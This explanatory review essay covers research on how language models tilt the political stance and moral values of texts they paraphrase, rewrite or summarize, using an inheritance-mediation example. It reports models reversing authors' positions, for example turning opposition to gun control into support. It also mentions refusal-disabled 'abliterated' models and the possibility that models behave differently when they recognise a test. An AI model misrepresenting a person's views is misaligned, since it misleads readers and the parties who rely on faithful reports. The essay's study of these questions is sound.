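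Most of these shifts match the positions of the American left, but two do not. Many people would expect a left-leaning model to favour atheists, and the rewrites did not. Gemma also made posts more favourable to both Clinton and Trump, which no single political lean would predict. Part of the bias may come from a tendency to write cheerfully, since making a post more upbeat often makes it sound friendlier to its subject. In one example, a Twitter user asked whether the country was so desperate that it would consider "a 60+ woman as president". Qwen3 32B rewrote this as a post about embracing "the power of experience", which raised the score from 0.035 to 0.985.

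That rewrite switched the post to the opposite side. The main analysis excludes all such reversals, on the grounds that users would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicts them. But a party to a dispute might never see the sanitized paraphrase of their statement, so the reversals may be the most important result for mediation. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that switched sides for Gemma 3 12B and GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest of the nine models.

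| Topic | Gemma: for → against | Gemma: against → for | Luna: for → against | Luna: against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4 | 60.8 | 0.9 | 18.8 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4 | 56.7 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Gun control | 0.2 | 31.6 | 0.6 | 20.8 |
| Abortion (Twitter posts) | 1.7 | 16.6 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7 | 11.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Donald Trump | 7.9 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
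| Death penalty | 21.8 | 0.3 | 11.2 | 1.6 |
| Atheism | 19.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

Luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma, but its reversals on feminism, climate change and gun control were almost as one-sided. By these scores, Luna turned about one in five posts opposing gun control into posts supporting it, but reversed fewer than one in a hundred of the posts supporting it. On atheism, Luna's few reversals leaned slightly in the opposite direction from Gemma's.

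Newer or larger models aren't always more faithful. Ministral 3 8B, from December 2025, reversed 59.4% of the posts against feminism, about the same share as Gemma. The larger Llama and Gemma models reversed fewer of these posts than their smaller versions, but the larger Qwen model reversed more.

Some reversals probably happen because the model misses sarcasm. One user wrote that ice was cracking in the summer, called it "SO ALARMING", and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral took the alarm literally and rewrote the post as a call for climate action. Sarcasm can't explain every case. When Llama 3.1 8B rewrote a post with a hashtag calling abortion murder, the new version praised a strong woman's courage and ended with a pro-choice hashtag.

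### How far to trust the scores

No human readers scored the rewrites, which Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The classifiers measure how closely a text resembles earlier texts from each side, so its style as well as its stance may affect the scores. If people who attacked feminism on Twitter tended to be rude and its supporters tended to write carefully, tidying up a rude post would move it towards the supporters' reference point even if its claim stayed the same.

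Some of the paper's examples suggest this happens. One user joked about repeatedly being asked whether they were going to be a vicar. The post scored 0.231 on atheism. Gemma's rewrite, which told the same joke at greater length and asked for prayers, scored 0.061. The rewrite sounds more religious, but neither version takes much of a position on atheism.

The classifiers also make mistakes on human writing. They correctly classified 86.6% of the Twitter posts and 90.1% of the argumentative sentences, but only 81.6% of the posts on feminism. Their error rate on the feminism posts, about 18%, is close to the rate at which Luna seemed to reverse posts against feminism. The comparison is rough because the researchers used only originals that the classifiers had labelled correctly, and the classifiers would usually label a lightly edited version correctly too. Still, if the classifiers tend to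 mistake opponents of feminism for supporters, choosing originals this way removes those mistakes from the originals and leaves them in the rewrites, which would look like a tilt towards feminism.

When the researchers put the reversed posts back into the analysis, the conclusions stayed the same. Most reversals went in the direction of the bias, so leaving them out had, if anything, made the tilt look smaller. The researchers also scored texts about abortion from one collection using reference points from the other. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 85%, so the scores don't depend much on whether a text is a tweet or a sentence from a web page. But people wrote both kinds of text, so this check doesn't rule out that the style of machine-written prose affects the scores.

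In the most informative check, the researchers added a line about political views to Gemma 3 12B's instructions and compared the results with those from the original instructions. They tested six versions of the line, ranging from "You strongly support conservative views" to "You strongly support liberal views". As the added line became more liberal, the bias in favour of Clinton rose and the bias in favour of Trump fell. As it became more conservative, the bias in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed.

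This is good evidence that the scores respond to real changes in stance, but weaker evidence that their zero point is correct. A classifier that added 0.05 to the score of every polished post on feminism would still show Gemma becoming more or less feminist as its instructions changed. The large, one-sided differences in the table are hard to explain by style alone, especially given the examples of reversed stances beside them. A small bias on a single topic, even if statistically significant, is much less certain until human readers confirm it.

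### The models' own opinions and the case of atheism

The tilt may occur because a model's own view of a topic influences its rewrites. To test this, Tsirtsis and colleagues asked each model to write a statement on each topic beginning with "I believe that", and scored these statements with the same classifiers. They then compared the scores with the biases in the rewrites across all tested combinations of model and topic.

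The correlation between a model's stated opinion and the bias it adds was 0.41, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The square of this is about 0.17, so stated opinion accounts for roughly a sixth of the variation in added bias. Even that may be too high, because the same classifiers scored both. If they overrate polished prose about feminism, they will overrate both the model's statement and its rewrites, making the two appear more closely related than they are.

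Atheism is an exception to this pattern, because the models expressed positive opinions about it when asked directly but tended to shift posts against it when rewriting them. The researchers call this surprising and don't explain it, but their examples suggest a reason. Many of the posts in favour of atheism use religious vocabulary to mock religion. In Gemma's rewrite of a post claiming that Jesus isn't dead because he was never real, his story "continues to inspire and challenge us today". Llama turned an argument that God is impossible because miracles are impossible into a warning against limiting God's power. Removing the mockery from such posts leaves a respectful post about Jesus or God. A direct question about atheism contains no mockery to remove, so the model's answer wouldn't show this effect.

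If that is right, the tilt on atheism comes from softening. Instructions to be courteous, even when applied equally, can hurt one side more if that side uses ridicule. This explanation would also mean that developers can't tell how a model will tilt other people's statements just by asking for its opinions.

### From single posts to a network

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated how such biases might spread through a network of about 81,000 Twitter users. Each user's opinion was a weighted average of their original view and the views their contacts appeared to express. When 60% of users passed all their posts about abortion through Gemma 3 12B, the average opinion eventually shifted by up to 8.9 times the bias from a single round of rewriting. The simulation assumes that people update their views this way and never stop using the tool. A mediation between two parties has no comparable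 network in which a bias could build up.

### One guideline in Grok's instructions

The company that deploys a model can also introduce a tilt. On X, formerly Twitter, the "Explain this post" feature uses the model Grok to give background on another user's post. X publishes Grok's instructions for this feature, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could recreate it and change the instructions one at a time.

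The study used 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, each from a different account. Grok explained each post five times, using three bullet points each time, which gave 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 then classified each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, a majority supported the post's side and only 4% opposed it. The researchers define support bias as the probability that a claim about a pro-life post is pro-life, minus the probability that a claim about a pro-choice post is pro-choice. They estimated it at 0.24 (95% credible interval 0.09 to 0.38). Grok was also slightly more likely to contradict pro-choice posts than pro-life ones, by 0.04.

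X's instructions contain four guidelines for a good answer. The third is to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", where "based" is internet slang for unafraid of disapproval. Including this guideline raised the support bias by 0.20, and without it neither bias was significant. None of the other three guidelines significantly increased both biases. Wachter and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the words about challenging mainstream narratives, but the experiment removed the whole guideline, so the request for "based" insights may also have contributed.

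Grok explained posts rather than paraphrasing them. It added its own claims beside each post and left the author's words unchanged, so readers could compare the two. The audit also covers only one topic and posts from 2016, and a different judge might define "neutral" differently. The result is still relevant to a paraphraser, because its operator will also write general instructions that mention no political side. X's guideline doesn't mention abortion, and a reviewer would have had trouble predicting before launch which side it would help. The operator could find out only by running posts from both sides with and without each line of the instructions, as the researchers did.

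### Other evidence on AI-assisted writing

Larger studies have measured the stance models take when they write from scratch. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) collected 3,916 phrasings that real users had used to ask for writing help, such as "write a blog about", and combined them with 212 political issues. They tested eight models from late 2024 on a reduced set of 636,000 prompts. Another model rated each response on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con".

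Each of the eight models took the same position in at least half of its responses on more than 70% of the issues, even when the prompt described the issue neutrally. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 issues, and its usual position was clearly positive or negative on 111 of them. Nobody would want balance on some of these issues, such as domestic violence. But on 20 issues with data on American voters, all the models were much closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

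In most cases the models argued for whichever side the user requested, though the researchers found stronger default positions harder to overcome. When a model rewrites a statement, the original text shows which side to take. A model's default position on gun control, for example, may have little effect on a clear statement and more on an ambiguous one.

Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, gives a reason to treat such measurements with care. He compared prompts made by inserting an issue into a template, as in *IssueBench*, with more natural, model-written prompts on three policy issues and three international conflicts. When the user's stance was neutral, the templates made the tested models appear to lean further in the direction suggested by the inserted text. Both human and model annotators found the templated prompts less realistic, and the model annotators distinguished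 the two kinds much more sharply than the human annotators did. A model that recognises a test may answer differently than it would for a user, although Chalkidis did not test this.

A model's stance also depends on the terms used in the prompt. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared models' answers to prompts that used each side's preferred terms, such as "estate tax" and "death tax". All ten models moved towards the side whose terms the prompt used. Among the seven open-weight models, switching terms reversed the stance in 9.8% of free-text answer pairs, though this figure ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model judged the answers.

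Such mimicry should help a paraphraser preserve the author's stance, since the author's own words push it that way. But if a mediating model also follows the wording it is given, a paraphraser that replaces "abandoned" with "moved away" may influence the mediator even when the stated verdict stays the same. *Stance Drift* allows for this possibility by measuring both steps together. One model writes an argument for the sender, and another helps the receiver work out which stance it expresses.

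Data from real online discussions complicate the idea that models tilt statements in one direction. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) compares posts and replies by liberal and conservative authors with and without a model's help. It found that models increased ideological polarization but moderated emotion. Similarly, writers in the British study of political paragraphs seemed both more extreme and less angry. If models make both liberals and conservatives more extreme, any tilt toward one side would be an additional effect. Outside events can also affect such data, and the researchers attribute one brief shift to the right to the referral of Donald Trump for criminal prosecution in December 2022.

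A tilt may do harm even when authors can check the rewrite, because their own views may shift too. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a model that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. Its suggestions changed both what these people wrote and what they said they believed in a survey afterwards. An author who approves a tilted rewrite may therefore agree with it partly because they have just read it.

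### Must aligned models lean left?

Most of these studies treat a political lean as a fault. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that developers can't remove it without giving up the goals of alignment, the process of training models to be helpful, harmless and honest. In his view, any model that is really harmless and honest must lean left.

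Hagendorff bases his argument about harmlessness on what developers train models to avoid, such as hate speech, harassment and exclusion. These prohibitions reflect concern for harm and fairness, the two moral foundations that liberals emphasise most. Conservatives also care about loyalty, authority and purity, but Hagendorff finds nothing in developers' published guidelines that requires models to uphold them. He concludes that a model trained on such guidelines will give more weight to liberal considerations.

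The argument about honesty is that an honest model accepts the scientific consensus on climate change and vaccines, which people on the far right reject more often than others do. Hagendorff cites research in which training models to be more truthful also moved them to the left. He concludes that researchers who want to remove this lean are in effect arguing against alignment, and that a neutral model would have to be indifferent to harm or treat false claims as equal to true ones.

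Models may lean left because developers left loyalty and authority out of their guidelines. That would not make the lean inevitable, since different guidelines could produce a different one. A rule to avoid harm also does not favor either political side by itself, because the result depends on whose harm counts and how much. Opponents of abortion think that it harms an unborn child, and opponents of gun control may think that it leaves people unable to defend themselves.

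Honesty is a better reason for the political lean on factual questions, such as whether human activity is warming the climate. It is much less relevant to whether a state should execute murderers, and irrelevant to whether a son owes his father a duty of care.

Hagendorff concedes that many studies of political bias have poor methods, and that models' positions vary with the topic and the phrasing of the question, but he still finds the agreement among so many studies convincing. Agreement is less convincing when the studies share a method, and Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found that results depend heavily on the method. On a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with parties, models agreed most with the left and less with each party further to the right. When they voted on actual Swiss referenda, they agreed most with two parties that he describes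 as centrist. Two models voted No on 83–94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones, which looks more like a bias against change than a political lean.

Models' political lean also varies with language. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models in 14 languages and found the most left-libertarian answers in English. The researchers could also shift the models' political orientation by altering a few internal components while the models ran. If the lean changes with language and can be adjusted this way, it is hard to describe as a necessary result of being harmless and honest. Hagendorff could reply that an adjusted model is less aligned, but he would then need to show that the same model is less harmless in one language than in another.

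Hagendorff's argument is also about the views a model expresses as its own, so even if it succeeded, it would not justify a tilt in paraphrases. A court interpreter who thinks a witness is wrong is still expected to translate what the witness said. Honesty, one of the standards Hagendorff defends, requires a paraphraser to report the author's position accurately, and a model that turns opposition to gun control into support fails to do that. Harmlessness might justify refusing to pass on a threat or a slur, but not attributing to someone a view they don't hold.

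## When a rewrite appeals to different values

A rewrite can keep an author's position but change the reason for it. Suppose a model rewrote the sibling's appeal to a son's duty as "An equal split would be shameful after three years of unpaid work." The verdict would be the same and just as strong, but the reason would now be fair reward for work.

The two reasons call for different settlements. If the sibling is complaining about unpaid work, a mediator could value the three years of nursing at a carer's wage, pay the sibling that sum from the estate and divide the rest equally. The brother could reply with a list of the bills he paid. Neither response addresses the complaint that he failed their father. The sibling may want him to admit that he did and may find the offer of a wage insulting, and a mediator who had read only the rewrite would not understand why.

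Greco and colleagues tested whether models change the moral basis of a text during ordinary editing, and they describe their study as the first to test this.

### How a text gets five scores

The texts came from five existing collections of English tweets, Reddit posts and news writing. People had labelled each text with the moral foundations it expressed or as non-moral. Twelve small open-weight models each did three tasks: revising a text to improve it and correct errors, rewriting it with the option to restructure the content, and continuing it with what might come next.

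The plain prompt only named the task. A second told the model to emphasize any moral dimension it detected and to return the text unchanged if it found none. A third named one moral foundation present in the text and told the model to strengthen or weaken it.

Greco and colleagues scored the results with ME2-BERT, a classifier trained to recognise moral foundations. It scores each text between 0 and 1 on each of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A foundation counts as present if its score is above 0.5.

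The researchers kept only texts on which ME2-BERT agreed completely with the human annotators. Of 80,700 texts with at least one moral label, 10,490 met this condition. They added the same number of non-moral texts, for a total of 20,980.

This selection makes the starting scores trustworthy, but it discards 87% of the moral texts, probably including many whose values are hard to spot. As in the study of political tilt, it also leaves the classifier's mistakes only in the rewrites' scores, where they look like changes in values. The study doesn't include scores for human paraphrases of the same texts, which would have shown how much change to expect from the classifier alone.

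### Vertical and horizontal shift

Greco and colleagues use two measures to compare a text's five foundation scores before and after editing. Vertical shift is the average change in the scores, which shows whether the text has become more or less moral overall. Horizontal shift is the change in the scores' ranking, which shows whether different foundations have become prominent.

Vertical shift gives extra weight to a score that crosses 0.5. Each score *x* is first converted to

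φ(*x*) = *x* + 0.5 / (1 + e^(−10(*x* − 0.5)))

The added term is close to 0 when *x* is well below 0.5 and close to 0.5 when *x* is well above 0.5. The vertical shift is φ(rewrite) − φ(original) averaged over the five foundations, and it can range from −1.5 to +1.5.

The table applies this to invented scores for the sibling's statement and the version about unpaid work.

| Foundation | Original | Rewrite | φ(original) | φ(rewrite) | Change |
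|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.53 | +0.17 |
| Fairness | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 1.14 | +0.92 |
| Loyalty | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.22 | −0.31 |
| Authority | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.28 | 0.36 | −0.92 |
| Purity | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |

The changes add up to −0.14, and dividing by five gives a vertical shift of about −0.03. The rise in fairness has cancelled the fall in authority. A vertical shift near zero therefore doesn't show that a model has preserved the values in a text.

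Horizontal shift is the share of foundation pairs whose order reverses in the rewrite. The five foundations form ten pairs. In the original, authority ranks first, followed by loyalty, care, fairness and purity. In the rewrite, fairness ranks first, followed by care, authority, loyalty and purity. Fairness now ranks above care, loyalty and authority, and care now ranks above loyalty and authority. Five of the ten pairs have reversed, so the horizontal shift is 0.5.

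Horizontal shift detects the replacement here, but it can also be high when nothing important has changed. Suppose a text scores 0.90 on fairness before and after editing, while its other scores go from 0.03 to 0.05 for care, 0.05 to 0.03 for loyalty, 0.04 to 0.02 for authority and 0.02 to 0.04 for purity. Four of the ten pairs of values have switched order, so the horizontal shift is 0.4, even though the text still appeals almost only to fairness.

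If one foundation stayed dominant and the other four were reordered at random, three of the ten pairs would reverse on average, giving a horizontal shift of 0.3. In a non-moral text all five scores should be low, so chance can reverse even more pairs.

### What the models changed

With the plain prompt, the models barely changed the overall moral intensity of texts when revising or rewriting them. They changed the rankings more, especially when rewriting. The table lists the eight standard models in order of horizontal shift when rewriting, and the last column gives the result of the prompt to emphasize moral content.

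| Model | Revise: horizontal | Rewrite: horizontal | Rewrite: vertical | Continue: vertical | Rewrite and emphasize: vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM | 0.095 | 0.147 | +0.015 | +0.405 | +0.549 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.105 | 0.158 | +0.007 | +0.388 | +0.283 |
| Falcon 3 | 0.124 | 0.179 | +0.011 | +0.400 | +0.187 |
| Mistral | 0.198 | 0.209 | +0.021 | +0.430 | +0.584 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.112 | 0.212 | +0.015 | +0.386 | +0.520 |
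| Yi 1.5 | 0.151 | 0.213 | +0.025 | +0.428 | +0.332 |
| Phi 3.5 | 0.199 | 0.221 | +0.022 | +0.454 | +0.724 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.168 | 0.232 | +0.049 | +0.339 | +0.539 |

When Llama 3.1 rewrote a text, about two of the ten pairs of foundations swapped order on average. But every horizontal shift in the table is below 0.3, the value expected from randomly reordering the four minor foundations. The figures therefore don't show whether the rewrites occasionally replaced the main value or never did.

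The evidence on individual foundations suggests that models don't replace one with another. Greco and colleagues report that no foundation stood out as systematically altered across tasks or models. Their closest example to the siblings' case is a set of news texts in which authority was the dominant foundation. They plotted the average scores before and after rewriting by Mistral, Falcon and Yi, and report no significant moral shift in plain revising or rewriting. If models regularly turned arguments about authority into arguments about fairness, those averages should have changed.

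So this study does not show that models generally replace duty with fair reward, and the direction of the reorderings that Greco and colleagues measured is unknown. A rewrite could still omit an individual party's reason even if there is no such pattern.

Continuing a text changed its moral content far more. The models usually strengthened the text's leading moral foundation and raised most of the others closer to it. When they continued non-moral texts, they tended to add moral content, mostly about authority and loyalty. Longer texts have more room for moral language, which may explain part of the rise. The result is still a reason to be wary of any paraphraser that fills in what a party left unsaid, because adding a missing reason is closer to continuing a text than to rewording it.

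Prompting the models to emphasize moral content raised scores sharply, even when they were only revising or rewriting. The models also added moral language to many neutral texts, despite being told to return such texts unchanged. The researchers did not test an instruction to preserve moral content, so these results don't show that mentioning morality in a prompt is always harmful.

When the prompt named a moral foundation, the models were better at intensifying it than at reducing it. Rewriting to intensify raised the named foundation's score by 0.215 to 0.705 across the twelve models. Rewriting to diminish lowered it by at most 0.213, and EuroLLM and Aya slightly raised it. Greco and colleagues found no common preference among the models for particular foundations. When rewriting to intensify, Qwen raised loyalty most and authority least, while Yi raised purity most and care least.

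### Models with their refusals removed

Safety training, which teaches models to avoid harmful content and refuse some requests, may be one cause of changed values. Four of the twelve models were "abliterated", meaning their internal workings had been altered to disable refusals. If the tendency to refuse also made models avoid certain moral arguments, the abliterated models should keep the original values better than the others.

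Only two of the four have an exact counterpart among the standard models, and the table compares those two pairs. The abliterated Phi comes from an earlier version than the standard Phi, and NeuralDaredevil has no counterpart in the study.

| Task and measure | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1, abliterated | Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 2.5, abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revise: horizontal | 0.112 | 0.152 | 0.105 | 0.082 |
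| Rewrite: horizontal | 0.212 | 0.245 | 0.158 | 0.123 |
| Continue: vertical | +0.386 | +0.392 | +0.388 | +0.223 |
| Rewrite and intensify: vertical | +0.462 | +0.705 | +0.400 | +0.215 |
| Rewrite and diminish: vertical | −0.094 | −0.116 | −0.120 | −0.080 |

Disabling refusals made Llama change texts more and Qwen change them less, in every row of the table. Because the two pairs gave opposite results, they don't support the idea that refusals cause the changes. They also don't rule out a broader effect of safety training, since abliteration targets refusals and may leave intact the polite and agreeable style that models learn from human ratings.

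Even a model with little safety training can change the values in a text it summarizes. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) describes how, in 2021, researchers asked an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize the principles of an Australian firearms law. The law makes owning a gun a privilege that depends on public safety. GPT-3's summary predicted the confiscation of all firearms and "the end of the right to self-defense", and urged Australians to tell their representatives to vote against the bill. It replaced public safety with an individual right and turned the law's support for gun control into opposition.

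*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports similar changes in other texts. GPT-3 turned a feminist critique by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice based on fixed ideas about the sexes, and Angela Merkel's humanitarian appeal into a case for controlling immigration. It better preserved the values in documents from the United Nations and UNESCO, perhaps because many countries had already agreed on the wording. The researchers attribute the changes to GPT-3's training text, which was 93% English and drew heavily on American sources.

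These are selected cases, drawn from texts the researchers chose because the values in them conflicted with those of most Americans. They show that a model can overwrite a value but not how often it does. GPT-3 also had little training in following instructions, so some of its summaries may have been closer to continuations of the text, where Greco and colleagues found the largest changes.

Research on models' internal activity is also consistent with the idea that models learn moral distinctions from ordinary text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which a text's moral foundations could be identified from a model's activations, which suggests that models can learn these distinctions without explicit moral training. That would explain how a model comes to represent duty and fairness separately, but not why it would replace one with the other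 in a rewrite.

### Newer models and the DAISY dilemmas

Greco and colleagues used models downloaded at the end of 2024, none with more than about nine billion parameters. They also ran a small test of the rewriting task with GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, on one news collection and the Reddit posts. GPT-4o preserved the original moral scores when given the plain prompt. No published study appears to have repeated the full experiment with newer models.

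Newer models may give different results. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave a wide range of models a moral foundations survey and compared their answers with those of a representative sample of people. The models relied on different foundations from the people and from one another, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. But a survey measures a model's own judgments, which can be a poor guide to how it edits, as the tilt on atheism showed. Abdulhai and colleagues studied editing by a newer model, GPT-5-mini, but their map of meaning doesn't identify which values changed.

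In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) built the DAISY dataset to test whether models follow their stated values when giving advice. The dataset offers incidental evidence of which values a model brings out when it can choose. GPT-4o wrote its 4,941 dilemmas by rewording 1,194 existing scenarios. The researchers classified the values using Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values instead of the moral foundations. In Schwartz's terms, benevolence means concern for people close to oneself, and security means safety and stability.

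In the first round, GPT-4o picked up to three values for each scenario and wrote a version based on each value. It picked benevolence and security so often that the researchers added a second round to produce more versions for the values it had picked less often. The finished dataset still has 950 dilemmas that centre on benevolence and 902 on security, but only 375 on universalism, which covers fairness and the welfare of people in general, and 222 on tradition.

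The prompt told GPT-4o to base each version on a different motivation, so this result does not measure drift. The scenarios may also have favored some values, since many were everyday personal problems, where concern for a relative or fear of a bad outcome comes up naturally. Without a comparison to people doing the same task, we can't tell how much of the imbalance came from GPT-4o.

If the preference did carry over to faithful paraphrasing, it could also distort the sibling's argument. "A son owes his father that duty" might become "I couldn't leave Dad to cope alone", which appeals to concern for the father's welfare. A mediator would see a caring child and might miss the claim that the brother had an obligation whether he cared or not.

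### Values expressed without moral words

The main doubt about Greco and colleagues' results is whether ME2-BERT can recognise a value when the text doesn't use the words usually associated with it. The sibling could have written: "I slept on the floor beside Dad's bed. My brother lives ten minutes away." Neither sentence contains a moral word, but most readers would understand the accusation. If a model added "so I deserve a larger share", a classifier might label the original neutral and the rewrite an appeal to fairness, when the rewrite had replaced one moral complaint with another.

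ME2-BERT is better equipped for such cases than a list of words, since its designers trained it to use the events and emotions in a text. Trained classifiers generally perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, and *Less Is Moral* (2026) counts ME2-BERT among recent attempts to solve this problem. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) suggests that the problem arises because a classifier has to give the same label to situations with little in common, so what it learns from one set of examples may not help with the next. In one of the paper's examples, throwing a child out of his own birthday party comes under authority, though it is little like neglecting a sick father.

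Greco and colleagues selected texts on which ME2-BERT matched the human annotators exactly, but other classifiers gave noticeably different answers on them. ME2-BERT's agreement with MoralBERT, another trained classifier, ranged from 0.54 to 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, depending on the moral foundation. Its agreement with MoralStrength, which relies on a moral word list, ranged from −0.07 to 0.08, no better than chance. A study using MoralStrength on these texts would therefore have started from mostly wrong scores.

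The siblings' dispute involves authority and loyalty, the moral foundations that are hardest to detect from vocabulary. In earlier research cited by *MFTCXplain*, people who placed more value on care, fairness or purity used more words associated with that foundation, but there was no such link for authority or loyalty. A classifier that relies on wording could therefore miss an appeal to family duty in the original, and then fail to detect that the rewrite removed it.

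A language model used as the judge can miss moral content. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models detected too little moral content unless the prompt pushed them to find more, and that specially trained classifiers did substantially better. Becker and colleagues examined moral arguments that models had failed to recognise and found that 43 of the 51 demands the models had missed were implicit.

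Rakshit and colleagues used a model judge instructed to leave out a value when in doubt. Its agreement with human annotators was respectable, at about 0.62, but the researchers acknowledge that it may miss values that a text only implies. Such a judge would suit a study that needs few false positives, but it would be a poor choice for detecting whether a paraphraser had dropped the sibling's unstated belief about what sons owe their fathers.

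## What summaries leave out or neutralize

A good paraphrase keeps every claim in the original, but a model writing a summary must choose which speakers, reasons and words to drop. If it tends to make similar choices each time, its summaries will show value drift even when every sentence is true.

Suppose three relatives write to the mediator about the siblings' house. The sibling who nursed the father calls an equal split shameful, because the brother failed in a son's duty. An aunt recalls that the father promised the house to whichever child looked after him. A cousin points out that the carer gave up a rented flat to move in and has nowhere else to live. A model summarizes all three letters in one sentence: "The relatives feel that the carer should receive a larger share."

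The summary omits the promise and the lost flat. It also merges three positions into one that none of the relatives took. The aunt's argument would give the sibling the whole house, while a right to keep living there might satisfy the cousin. Finally, it neutralizes the accusation against the brother by replacing "shameful" with a preference about shares. A paraphrase can also neutralize, as the softening of single statements showed, but it doesn't have to omit or merge anything.

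Merging is probably the hardest of these changes to notice, because each relative could read the merged sentence, recognize something like their own view and approve it. The loss of the promise or the word "shameful" is easier to notice, since anyone who looks for either will find it missing.

### Charged words in news summaries

Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, tested how much of a text's moral wording a model keeps when summarizing it. They used 400 news articles in which annotators had marked each word for an event or action as morally charged or neutral. About a fifth of these words were charged. In one article, environmental groups condemn an American climate plan. A summary that reads "The NGOs criticized the US plan" is accurate but doesn't show how strong the condemnation was.

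Three open-weight models summarized 60 of the articles in at most 200 words each. The researchers compared five prompts:

- Plain: write a summary.
- Direct: write a summary that preserves the author's moral framing.
- Model's own list: first list the morally charged words, then keep as many of them as possible.
- Classifier's list: keep as many as possible of the words that a smaller model, trained on the annotators' labels, has picked out.
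- Annotators' list: keep as many as possible of the words that the annotators marked in that article.

The annotators' list is an upper limit, since nobody would annotate an article by hand before asking for a summary. The table gives the results for Llama 3 70B, which generally did best on standard measures of summary quality. Media researchers and members of the public rated how well the moral framing survived on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column gives the share of the media researchers' comments that complained about moral language added to a neutral passage.

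| Prompt | Charged words kept (articles average 19.08) | Public rating | Researchers' rating | Comments on added framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.85 | 3.15 | 2.83 | 2.6% |
| Direct | 6.49 | 3.22 | 3.46 | 14.3% |
| Model's own list | 7.31 | 3.20 | 3.67 | 23.4% |
| Classifier's list | 8.75 | 3.40 | 3.96 | 2.4% |
| Annotators' list | 10.02 | 3.33 | 3.71 | 16.7% |

A plain summary kept about 31% of an article's charged words. The articles average about 25 sentences, so a plain summary, at 153 words, is perhaps a quarter to a third as long as its source. A model that treated charged and neutral words alike would also lose most of the charged ones, so the 31% figure alone doesn't show that the model neutralized anything.

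The ratings are better evidence. The 62 members of the public highlighted the passages they considered morally framed and rated how well each summary preserved them. They rated the summaries made with the classifier's or the annotators' list above the rest, though the gain over a plain summary was at most a quarter of a point. The eight media researchers, who compared summaries of 24 articles, saw a bigger difference. Of their comments on plain summaries, 57.9% were about lost moral framing, compared with 2.4% of their comments on summaries made with the classifier's list. With so few articles, the differences among the other four prompts could be due to chance.

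Quotations made up 9% of the articles' text but contained 16% of the morally charged words. Articles averaged 4.27 quoted passages, plain summaries averaged 1.15, and summaries made with any of the three lists of charged words averaged more than three. A quotation preserves the strength of a judgment and, unlike a list of charged words, also shows whose judgment it is.

Letting the model find the charged words itself was riskier. Its lists matched the annotators' choices much less closely than the classifier's did, and nearly a quarter of the comments on the resulting summaries were complaints about added moral framing. The models that Greco and colleagues tested had a similar fault.

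More charged words did not always make a better summary. Summaries made with the annotators' list kept the most charged words but received slightly lower ratings than those made with the classifier's list. Liscio and colleagues suspect that fitting in so many of these words crowded out the main points. Among summaries from the same prompt, the number of charged words did not correlate significantly with the public's ratings. Counting words also wouldn't detect a summary that kept "shameful" but applied it to the sibling's behaviour instead of the brother's.

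### Do summaries move towards the political centre?

Several web browsers can now summarize the news article on the screen. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) audited this feature in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. They had each browser summarize 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, divided equally among left, centre and right. GPT-5.2 rated the slant of the articles and of all 41,331 summaries on a five-point scale from far left to far right.

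Averaged over the three browsers, 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones received a less slanted summary, and 94.7% of neutral articles received a neutral one. The browsers therefore seem to have a neutral point close to the middle of GPT-5.2's scale. A neutral point is a stance that a model leaves unchanged and shifts other stances towards. However, about seven in ten slanted articles received summaries that were no less slanted.

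Chrome and Comet treated left-leaning and right-leaning articles about equally, but Edge reduced the slant of 53% of right-leaning articles and only 34% of left-leaning ones. A separate rating of each text's attitude to the two main parties showed another imbalance in all three browsers. On average, the summaries removed the favourable attitude from 41.2% of articles that favoured Republicans and the hostile attitude from 22.6% of articles that were hostile to them.

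Summaries were more likely to drop an article's stance on Republicans if it was favourable than if it was hostile. But hostile articles outnumbered favourable ones by 4,203 to 835, so at these rates the summaries dropped hostility from about 950 articles and favour from about 340. Someone who read all the summaries would probably see kinder coverage of Republicans than someone who read all the articles. Xia and colleagues suggest that the difference in rates may simply reflect how the articles express the two attitudes.

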